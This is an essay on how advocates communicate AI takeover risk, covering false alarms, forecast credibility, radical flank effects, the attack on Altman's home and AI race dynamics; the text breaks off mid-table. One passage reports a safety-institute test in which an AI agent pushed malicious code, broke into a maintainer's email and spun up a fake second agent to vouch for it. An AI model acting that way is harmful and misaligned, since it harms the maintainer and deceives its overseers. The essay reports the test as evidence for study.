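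A student who loses play money has little reason to panic or resent the forecaster, so it matters whether the effect also appears when lives are at stake. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter looked for it in American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Holding other factors constant, they estimated that places where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places) would have 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They also found that warning more readily would not save lives, because the extra false alarms would roughly cancel the benefit.

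However, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that the actual share of tornado warnings that were false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents took shelter. Residents' beliefs about how often warnings were false had no relation to the true figure, and those who thought false alarms were more common were, surprisingly, more likely to take protective action. According to the paper, about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy.

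Deaths are better evidence of what people do than survey answers are. But places with many false alarms may also differ in ways that a statistical model doesn't capture, such as how sturdy the houses are. False alarms probably do some damage, but a warning system can probably be wrong most of the time and still keep much of its audience.

The tornado evidence is less reassuring for AI risk, for at least two reasons. People in the southeastern United States know that tornadoes exist, so after a false alarm they conclude only that this one missed. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so a failed warning can make people doubt that one is possible. Also, unlike the weather service, AI safety advocates have well-funded opponents who keep a list of their mistakes.

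### Does admitting uncertainty help?

Being open about uncertainty, as Ó hÉigeartaigh advises, could damage experts' credibility if listeners take it as a sign of ignorance. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with a total of 5,780 people.

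In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single number, another saw the number with a range (such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed), and a third saw the number with a statement that it could be "somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with the number alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague wording. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Trust in the people who wrote the report was about the same with the range (4.58) as with the number alone (4.55). It was lower with the vague wording (4.19), but that drop did not reappear in the second experiment.

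These statements were about the present, and van der Bles and colleagues note that people treat uncertainty about the future differently. An unemployment range also comes from a survey with a known margin of error, whereas a researcher who puts the risk of an AI takeover at 10% is reporting a judgement, and another careful researcher might say 1% or 90%. Still, both lines of research support giving a number rather than hedging in words.

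Stating a probability can also make people less cautious than they should be. In an earlier version of the road-salting game, LeClerc found that when the chance of freezing was between about 17% and 23%, students who saw that probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, although salting was the better choice. They seem to have taken a low probability as a reason to do nothing. An advocate who honestly says "10%" may earn an audience's trust, but the audience may then decide that 10% isn't much, even when the outcome is the end of human control.

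### Which forecasts can turn out wrong

In November 2026 Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and "meaningful risks" within six to twelve months, as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia from a lecture series in Toronto. Christiano helped to invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His warning was therefore a change of mind, which ought to count for more than another warning from someone who has been giving them for twenty years.

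Part of this is clear. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" on Earth. Anyone who tried to stop them, including the president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. By November 2029 it should be obvious whether a takeover has happened.

But "high risk" does not specify a probability, so three quiet years would not show that Christiano was wrong. Christiano has given a figure for a shorter period, which Constantin (2026) reports in the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Even that estimate is very hard to test. Suppose an onlooker thinks the true risk for the year is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. A year without a takeover has a 90% chance if the first estimate is right and a 99.9% chance if the second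 is, so after such a year the onlooker's confidence in the first should fall from 50% to about 47%.

If no AI takeover happens, most audiences will remember that Christiano warned of one. A speaker who correctly gives an event a 10% chance can therefore lose credibility the nine times out of ten that it doesn't happen.

Weather forecasters can regain credibility after false alarms, because eventually a tornado follows a warning and people see that the forecast was right. Someone who warns of an AI takeover can't recover this way, because if the takeover happens, it will be too late for regained credibility to matter. Until then, the public record can contain only warnings that turned out to be wrong and warnings that could still come true.

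Some advocates avoid the problem by leaving out the date. The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for example, includes no year, so a year passing without disaster doesn't disprove it. But a warning without a date gives politicians no particular reason to act this year.

A better protection is to make smaller forecasts that can come true in time to matter. Christiano made one of these too. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, there would be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year of the forecast. The forecast is about what AI can do, so people could see it come true before anything terrible happened. If no such system appears, he would still lose some credibility, since an onlooker who began evenly split between him and someone who thought it practically impossible should drop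 to about 40% confidence in him.

Forecasts about how AI will behave are even easier to check. Field describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to the software site GitHub. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent broke into the maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the code. Researchers had warned for years that AI systems might deceive the people supervising them. The episode was far from a takeover, but evidence like this can restore credibility after a forecast tied to a specific date has failed.

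### Warnings from people who keep building

Company leaders face suspicion about their sincerity, whatever their forecasting record, because they warn that AI could end humanity while spending enormous sums to build it. Axios reports that critics see such warnings as hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing". A warning that a product might overpower humanity can help sell it by implying that it is very capable.

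A second suspicion is that the companies want rules that would keep out competitors. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. The charge is plausible, since established firms in many industries have welcomed rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. It fits OpenAI's later conduct less well, because in 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from the developers of the largest models. A firm that had invented the danger to get itself regulated would presumably have supported the bill.

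Young Americans distrust the executives in charge of AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a CNBC survey that asked more than 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Sixty-nine percent said they did not trust Sam Altman, and 70% said the same of Elon Musk. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35%.

Yet in the Politico poll that Landymore reports, only 26% of Americans thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. The two polls asked different people different questions, but a person can distrust AI leaders and still believe their warnings. If anything, someone who thinks Altman is irresponsible has more reason to fear what OpenAI is building.

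Several politicians reacted this way to Coxon's resignation. Axios quotes Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, as saying the companies are in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Murphy accepted the companies' account of the danger and used it against them. The public also seems to want someone other than the companies to set the standards. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll, found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

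The suspicion may do more harm to advocates who have nothing to sell. A forum post, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety*, argues that people "smell a rat" when these two talk about extinction and then suspect everyone else who does. According to the post, most listeners assume that if AI might kill everyone, it should be shut down, so a speaker who accepts the risk but opposes a shutdown sounds dishonest. Others in the thread objected that there are many reasonable policies between banning data centres and cheering for the labs. That is true, but the post may well be right about how people react to such speakers. Its only evidence is the author's impressions, and the Politico figures suggest that the problem affects a minority.

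A warning seems to be more convincing when the speaker gives something up to make it. Amodei had been issuing similar warnings for years, but Coxon, a junior employee who quit, set off the national argument. This is only one case, and an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face had already unsettled Washington, but the explanation is plausible. Executives can give something up too. The same month, according to Landymore, Amodei called on the top American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development, and Altman and Musk endorsed the idea. A real slowdown would cost them money, although an agreement among the leaders might also benefit whoever was ahead when it began.

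Christiano is an awkward case because he recently joined OpenAI's board. Forbes Australia described him as "formerly of OpenAI", which made him look like an independent scientist, while Constantin's headline called him an "OpenAI board member". But his proposal does little to promote OpenAI. Patel reports that he wants the labs to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

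Independent speakers can also lose the credibility they gain from having no product to sell. In *Your hot takes are killing your credibility*, a staff member of the campaign group ControlAI advises experts on AI risk not to comment publicly on any other political dispute, because opponents can use one unrelated opinion to dismiss AI risk altogether. A commenter doubted this would work, saying audiences are good at guessing an expert's politics anyway.

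### Nanotechnology and the "grey goo" warning

People who fear early publicity often point to nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book for general readers, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", microscopic machines that would build objects molecule by molecule and might also copy themselves. Drexler was mostly enthusiastic, but warned that runaway copies could consume the living world, which became known as the "grey goo" scenario. He did not publish the full technical case, *Nanosystems*, until 1992.

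Grey goo, a scenario in which machines consume the planet, became famous in 2000 when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about it in Wired. It became the best-known idea in nanotechnology just as the US government was starting its National Nanotechnology Initiative, from which chemists and materials scientists in the field stood to receive funding.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in Scientific American in 2001 that an assembler placing atoms one at a time would need many tiny "fingers", which would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let the atoms go. Drexler replied that his proposal had never involved such fingers. He argued that an assembler could build things by guiding chemical reactions, similar to the way molecular machines in living cells do. In letters that Chemical & Engineering News published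 in December 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes need water, which limits what they can make, and accused Drexler of having frightened children with a monster that could never exist.

That same week President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. Most federal money paid for work on new materials, electronics and medicine, and very little went to Drexler's programme. An earlier version of the bill included a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's subject. The final law replaced it with a study of molecular self-assembly, which chemists were already working on. In 2004 Drexler told Nature that it had been a mistake to use the term "grey goo" at all.

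Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, examined the episode in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a 2017 study for the funder Open Philanthropy. He compared the episode with cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. In both cases, the founders appealed to the public before they had done much technical work, and they got plenty of press. Established scientists resented the attention going to ideas backed by so little technical work, and some wrongly believed that the ideas had also attracted large sums of money. Their hostility probably made it harder for both fields to grow.

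This is a reasonable account of how publicity can backfire, but it doesn't show that publicity was the main cause. Both fields also had weak evidence. Nobody had built an assembler or knew how to, and a chemist who agreed with Smalley would have turned down Drexler's grant application even if Wired had never mentioned grey goo. A field with strong early results and just as much frightening publicity would help separate the two explanations, and gene splicing comes close. The biologists who met at Asilomar had alarmed the public, but their experiments worked and their field flourished.

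Publicity may also have helped to bring about the funding that Drexler didn't get. He had described the promise of nanotechnology to a Senate subcommittee in 1992, years before the government set up its programme. Other scientists could then use the excitement he had stirred up while disowning him. Grey goo gave them another reason to disown him, since they were asking Congress for billions and did not want to answer questions about the end of the world.

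The scare didn't stop officials from taking nanotechnology's more ordinary dangers seriously, though its most extreme risk dropped out of the discussion. In an article in The Conversation, Andrew Maynard, who worked on the risks of nanotechnology in the early 2000s, and a colleague describe how government agencies, companies and outside groups dealt with its effects on health and the environment. They credit this wide consultation with helping the technology to succeed.

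In 2005, AI safety was rather like Drexler's field, with a few outsiders, a frightening story and no experiments. The resemblance is much weaker now. Drexler never won over the leading chemists, whereas Hinton and Bengio are among those warning about AI. Grey goo also stayed imaginary, while researchers can now test real AI systems for deception. Officials could still dismiss extinction risk as science fiction, as they did grey goo, and fund only work on fraud, faulty products and cyberattacks. Publicity alone probably wouldn't cause this, but publicity followed by several years without new evidence might.

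## Do protests and extreme voices discredit the moderates?

The chemists who disowned Drexler came out of the quarrel well, and arguing against him may even have made them look more sober. But AI researchers who work with officials worry that people will lump them together with the loudest protesters outside an AI company's offices, or with someone who attacks such a company.

Radical activists can help or hurt the moderates in their movement. A group that writes to senators may look reasonable next to activists who smash windows, and so gain support. But people who dislike the window-smashers may decide that the letter-writers are no different. The sociologist Herbert Haines named this the radical flank effect in 1984, after finding that white donors gave more to moderate civil rights groups such as the NAACP as more radical Black organisations became prominent.

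Whether radicals help or hurt the moderates depends largely on whether the public sees the two groups as separate. People who can't tell them apart can't prefer the moderates to the radicals, and will probably judge the whole movement by acts like breaking windows.

### What extreme tactics cost the people who use them

Activists who use extreme tactics usually lose support themselves. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about protests for causes such as animal rights, banning abortion and opposing Trump. Some protests were peaceful, and others involved blocking highways or vandalism. The extreme protests lowered support for the movement in all six experiments and for its cause in five. Participants thought the extreme actions were immoral and identified less with the protesters.

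Sharing the protesters' politics made little difference. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists after reading that they had blocked the entrance to a clinic. *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (Dolan, 2020) reports a total of 3,399 participants and quotes Feinberg as saying that extreme protests against Trump made people more willing to support him.

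Activists seem to expect the opposite. The researchers also surveyed 121 of them, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, which they thought would win the public over.

Disruption attracts attention, which can be worth some unpopularity. Cathy Rogers, who studies protest movements, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the roadblocks, but Rogers's research group credits the roadblocks with making insulation a prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. AI safety advocates have less to gain from disruption than they did a few years ago, because by September 2026 a junior employee could set off a national argument by resigning.

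### Do the moderates gain?

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports the best-known experiments on how radicals affect support for moderates. The experiments separated radical demands from radical tactics, which usually go together.

In the climate experiment, 1,656 people first read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, others that it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members were described as either holding peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaging company property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group, Global Warming Warning, and rated their support for it. An earlier experiment with 1,116 people used the same design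 with animal rights groups. In that experiment, the extreme activists threw blood and entrails on streets and meat trucks, and some advocated violence against farmers.

The table gives average support for the moderate group, which differed only in the company it kept.

| The other group's demands and tactics | Animal rights: support for the moderates (7-point scale) | Climate: support for the moderates (100-point scale) |
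|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate demands, extreme tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical demands, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical demands, extreme tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Extreme tactics by the other group slightly raised support for the moderates in both experiments, by about 0.14 standard deviations. Support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the climate one, averaged over the other group's demands. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

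Radical demands made no significant difference to support for the moderates, but they reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, calling for an end to all use of animals cut a group's support from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop caused by extreme tactics.

These experiments weaken a popular argument among AI safety advocates, that somebody should demand a worldwide shutdown so that testing rules look mild by comparison. In the experiments, a bold demand did little to help anyone else. But the comparison isn't exact, because most readers use meat or petrol every day and would miss them, while most voters wouldn't soon notice if work on superintelligence stopped. Since 64% of Americans already say that AI is developing too fast, voters may not see a pause as radical.

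Simpson and colleagues point out that their design made people more likely to contrast the two groups, because they read about one after the other. In ordinary life, someone might hear about a riot in March and a lobbying group in June, and remember only that both had something to do with the climate.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues at Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

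The United Nations was holding its annual climate summit at the same time, so the rise alone is weak evidence. More usefully, people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to show the largest increases in support for Friends of the Earth and identification with it. For each extra point of awareness, support rose by an estimated 0.09 points and identification by 0.14. If those estimates are in the survey's own units, the 0.21-point rise in average awareness would account for only about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support.

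Even that may be an overstatement, because answering the first survey could have made people notice both groups more. Claims of awareness were also unreliable, since around 60% of people said they had heard of an organisation the researchers had made up. Growing awareness of Just Stop Oil wasn't linked to more support for climate policies or more willingness to act for Friends of the Earth.

A larger experiment found that a moderate group did not benefit from being compared with more extreme protesters. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a survey of 8,001 French citizens who read about a peaceful march, an occupied office, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, for joining the climate movement and for policies such as a carbon tax.

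Other results fall in between. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) found that a violent group raised support for peaceful groups in the same movement in a British experiment with 485 people. In an American experiment with 455 people, the peaceful group didn't clearly gain, but the violent group lost support by comparison with it. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two more experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which disruptive protest could turn people against the activists but did not reduce support for the wider movement.

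The reaction may also depend on the audience's politics. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of Last Generation, a group known for blocking roads, increased over 30 days, news articles and comments at left-leaning outlets became more favourable to the school strikers of Fridays for Future than the researchers' baseline predicted, while comments at right-leaning outlets became more hostile. The gains did not last, and over longer periods, heavier coverage of Last Generation went with less support for Fridays for Future in comments at left-leaning outlets than the baseline predicted.

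The French result deserves the most weight because the sample was large and representative and the researchers registered their plan in advance. Together, the studies suggest that extreme tactics reliably hurt the people who use them and sometimes help moderates a little. Clear harm to moderates is harder to find, though it appeared in some of the German reader comments. Advocates therefore have good reason to avoid violence and vandalism themselves, but less reason to fear that other people's roadblocks will discredit them.

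### How AI protesters have behaved

Most AI protesters have combined a radical demand with tame tactics. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. The hunger strikers of 2025 put only themselves at risk. Transformer estimated that a rally called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. One of the rally's demands was that company leaders commit to pausing if everyone else did.

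The group Stop AI has gone further, and police have arrested some of its members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI publicly condemned violence.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Between three and four in the morning on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), prosecutors say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses and told security guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside.

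Moreno-Gama had apparently spent time among people worried about AI risk. According to court filings, he warned of "impending extinction" in his writings (Newsday, 2026). Over a couple of years, he reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord chat server under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. A blog in his name also discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

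He faces state and federal charges. The state charges, which include attempted murder, carry a sentence of 19 years to life. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). His lawyers called the case "a property crime at best", as Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports. In July his public defender said he had acute psychosis at the time and was now getting treatment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

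PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety also quickly condemned it. On Reddit and Instagram, many people who seemed to have no connection with AI safety were delighted. One Reddit user admired the skill of anyone who could "pour a good cocktail in this weather", and an Instagram user asked where to contribute to the bail fund. Transformer compares the mood to the online cult of Luigi Mangione, who is charged with murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

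Comments like these are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, since people who are upset by an attempted firebombing are less likely to post a joke about it. But the comments do suggest that some people saw the attack as a blow against a billionaire and didn't think about extinction at all. Those people would have had no reason to think worse of AI researchers.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that OpenAI global affairs chief Chris Lehane and other industry insiders did blame the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", a label that industry-backed super PACs apply to the AI safety community in general. Simpson and colleagues had already described this tactic. They expected the benefit to moderates to shrink, and perhaps turn into harm, if opponents could persuade the public that a movement's factions were really one group.

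Moderates are easier to blame when an attacker acts alone. The people in the experiments read about two organisations with different names and methods, and could reject one in favour of the other. No one has named a radical organisation that Moreno-Gama belonged to. The organisation in the news stories was PauseAI, which bans lawbreaking, so a reader looking for a group to blame would find one that is moderate, at least in its tactics.

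If the attack discredited concern about AI, the polls don't show it. Two months later, Pew's measure of concern about AI was about the same as it had been since 2023. In September, several senators repeated Jacob Coxon's warning without seeming to worry about whom they might be associated with. But people can be concerned about AI without trusting the organisations that campaign on it, so the attack could have hurt PauseAI's reputation without changing the poll results or the senators' willingness to repeat the warning.

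### The Center for AI Safety and John Sherman

Moderates can try to distance themselves from extreme voices, as the Center for AI Safety did with John Sherman, the former television producer who favours a broad coalition. It hired him as director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced of a podcast in which he said the right response to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down".

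The center said that statements with such connotations did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that once the public learned of the risk, it would reasonably want to shut AI down. He now runs two groups that campaign on AI risk.

The center was sensible to part with Sherman quickly, because an organisation whose main asset is a statement signed by eminent scientists can't have a spokesman who talks about arson. But ending his employment couldn't stop him from campaigning on the same issue, or stop a hostile journalist from mentioning that he had worked there.

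### Why separation is harder for AI safety

Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for half a century when Just Stop Oil appeared, and few people would confuse the two. Ostarek's survey also included a short description of each group. Social Change Lab itself suggests that moderates may benefit most in large movements like this one, where people can easily tell them from radicals.

AI safety is much smaller, and the same people are active in different parts of it. Trazzi, one of the hunger strikers, organised the March rally outside Anthropic. Its speakers included Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, which had earlier decided to leave organising protests to others. Trazzi had also been a fellow in a programme that trains people to make videos about AI safety.

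Money connects the groups too. Over the past decade a few wealthy donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on organisations and grants concerned with existential risk. Two of the most influential, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. Many leading figures share donors and speak at conferences on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, calls the whole network the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

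A shared donor doesn't mean a research institute approves of a protest, or even knew about it. Climate groups have overlapping donors as well. But if an AI safety institute wants to tell an official "we have nothing to do with those people," that is often only partly true.

For now, moderates have some protection because people who have never heard of them can't blame them for a protest. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded the video programme, says that outside Silicon Valley and Washington the public's usual response to AI safety people is "Who are you guys?" Officials and journalists are more likely to know about the connections between moderates and protesters, so Leicht's warning about moderates taking the blame is more plausible for them than for voters. The expert strategy depends on these officials and journalists, but all the experiments above tested ordinary members of the public, so they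 don't show whether a congressional aide would cancel a meeting because of something a protester did.

### Organised politics as a lawful outlet

Some advocates argue that campaigning makes violence less likely. Transformer points out that climate activists have warned for decades that civilisation is at stake, yet oil executives have not faced the wave of attacks one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. This may be because people frightened about the climate can join a group, lobby a politician or march. If AI safety organisations stay quiet, people will still hear that AI might kill everyone, but they will have fewer lawful ways to respond.

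The climate movement has a good record of avoiding attacks on people, but a worse record on property damage. In 2017 two American activists admitted damaging the Dakota Access oil pipeline and destroying machinery, at a cost of millions of dollars. The Altman case also weakens the argument that lawful groups prevent violence by giving people an outlet, because the suspect had already found PauseAI. The group was open to him, had a clear rule against breaking the law, and offered letters to write and meetings to attend.

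One case involving a possible psychosis can't settle the question, especially since nobody can count the people a local group has talked out of doing something stupid. What an angry person hears inside the group probably also matters. If any company in any country could build the fatal system, burning down one office would not prevent it, so the argument for an international treaty is also an argument against firebombs. A local organiser who knows the members can explain this to them and may notice when one of them is unwell. Both are much harder on a public chat server with someone who has posted 34 messages in two years.

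## How could a warning about AI make people build it faster?

A defence minister or an investor who hears that AI could end humanity might respond by wanting to own the technology. That could do much more harm than the very few people who respond by attacking a company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, explains how this could happen in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a post on his blog Cold Takes.

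Karnofsky imagines someone trying to interest a friend in AI risk. The friend won't care that careless development is dangerous without first believing that AI could become extremely powerful within their lifetimes, so the conversation starts there. But AI's power is also easier to understand than its danger. The friend grasps only the first idea and rushes to make sure that the right people or the right country build powerful AI first.

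### The competition frame and the caution frame

In Karnofsky's terms, the friend has adopted the competition frame, in which the main question is who builds powerful AI first. People who think this way want to invest heavily, move fast and treat other countries as opponents. People in the caution frame worry mainly that everyone could lose, either because AI forms dangerous goals of its own or because people rush to seize power. They want to slow down, agree on safety standards and improve relations between the major powers. Each group tends to see the other's preferred policies as harmful.

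Karnofsky has some sympathy with both frames, but he expects the competition frame to prevail by default. He worries most about national security officials, who he thinks are preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and take little interest in dangers that threaten every country at once.

He considers two kinds of message risky on their own. One is that powerful AI matters enormously and may arrive soon. The other is that AI is dangerous, with little explanation of how, or with an explanation of only the risks that are easy to understand. Listeners who hear that AI is dangerous may infer that it is powerful, and again decide to try to build it first. They may also relax too early. If AI systems stop misbehaving in obvious ways, people who never learned that a system might hide its aims could conclude that researchers have solved the problem.

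Karnofsky would rather people explained that a misaligned AI could turn on whoever built it, and why reassuring test results might be misleading. He favors long conversations with people who already trust the speaker, rather than posts that go viral.

By this standard, the one-sentence statement of 2023 was risky. It did not explain how AI could cause extinction, and it compared AI with nuclear war, which could lead an official to see AI as a weapon worth having. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does much better because even someone who reads only the title learns that the builder dies too.

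Karnofsky writes that he has seen listeners react like the friend in several important cases, but that he shouldn't give examples, so readers can't check this claim. He still doesn't think raising awareness has done more harm than good. In his view, the world might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived without it, but almost nobody would have been working on the risk.

His worry was also more pressing when few people believed AI would be powerful. Investors no longer need an AI safety advocate to tell them it could be valuable. A new warning can add little to that belief, but people can still learn from it that AI could be dangerous, which is the part of the message they missed.

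### Attention as a hazard

Even a message that people understand correctly can do harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists ways true information can be dangerous. One is the attention hazard, where drawing attention to a powerful idea increases risk even though the idea is already public. For example, experts who concentrate on defending against viruses may show an attacker, who has countless methods to choose from, which one they fear most.

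The comparison with AI is imperfect because Bostrom's attacker wants to cause harm, whereas a company that reads about an AI takeover wants profits and would rather avoid the takeover. A clear explanation of the danger, which would only encourage the attacker, might therefore discourage the company.

Trying to suppress an idea can also backfire, because people may infer that a secret is valuable. Bostrom gave the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He thought even studying existential risk might do more harm than good, though he liked to believe that it reduced the risk on balance.

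### How talk of a race can help to create one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that talk of an AI race, like an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation instead.

If American officials believe that China is racing to build superintelligence, they may speed up American development, and Chinese officials who see this may speed up too, even if the original belief was false. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh now calls the supposed race for lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction" that could come true because people believe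 it.

Talk of a race also makes agreements harder to reach. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that each power becomes wary of binding limits because they might restrain it more than its rival. In the summer of 2025, the White House declared a race for "global dominance" at the start of its AI plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

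AI safety advocates are not the main source of this talk. Companies have used it to ask for government contracts and to oppose regulation. For instance, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

But some people who understand the danger still want to be first. Transformer reports that Amodei, despite his warnings, has favoured a plan in which allied countries would scale up AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals. A better explanation could change the mind of Karnofsky's friend, but someone who understands the danger and expects a less careful rival to build AI anyway needs evidence that the rival will stop.

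An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the United States and China are already in this position, because both know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control if they found falling behind unacceptable.

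Other writers think that officials who reason this way misjudge their own interests. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it would make both war between great powers and loss of control more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, so they think winning would bring less benefit than it seems.

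Bostrom gives a more selfish reason to slow down. A country far ahead in military technology can't keep its discoveries secret for long, so inventing new weapons faster may only help its enemies get them sooner. It might be safer for that country to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. This is good advice for a country with a large lead, but it is of little use to one that is barely ahead.

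### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show why the size of the lead matters. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

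Suppose two teams each know how capable the other is. A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a safe win by its rival at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The leader is ahead by an amount Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety below s − Δ. Its expected payoff from overtaking is therefore just under s − Δ, because a safe win is worth 1 and it would have that probability of succeeding. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

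s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without making it worthwhile for the follower to overtake. It therefore chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The table shows how a warning might change this, depending on how people react.

| Effect of the warning | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
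|---|---|---|---|---|
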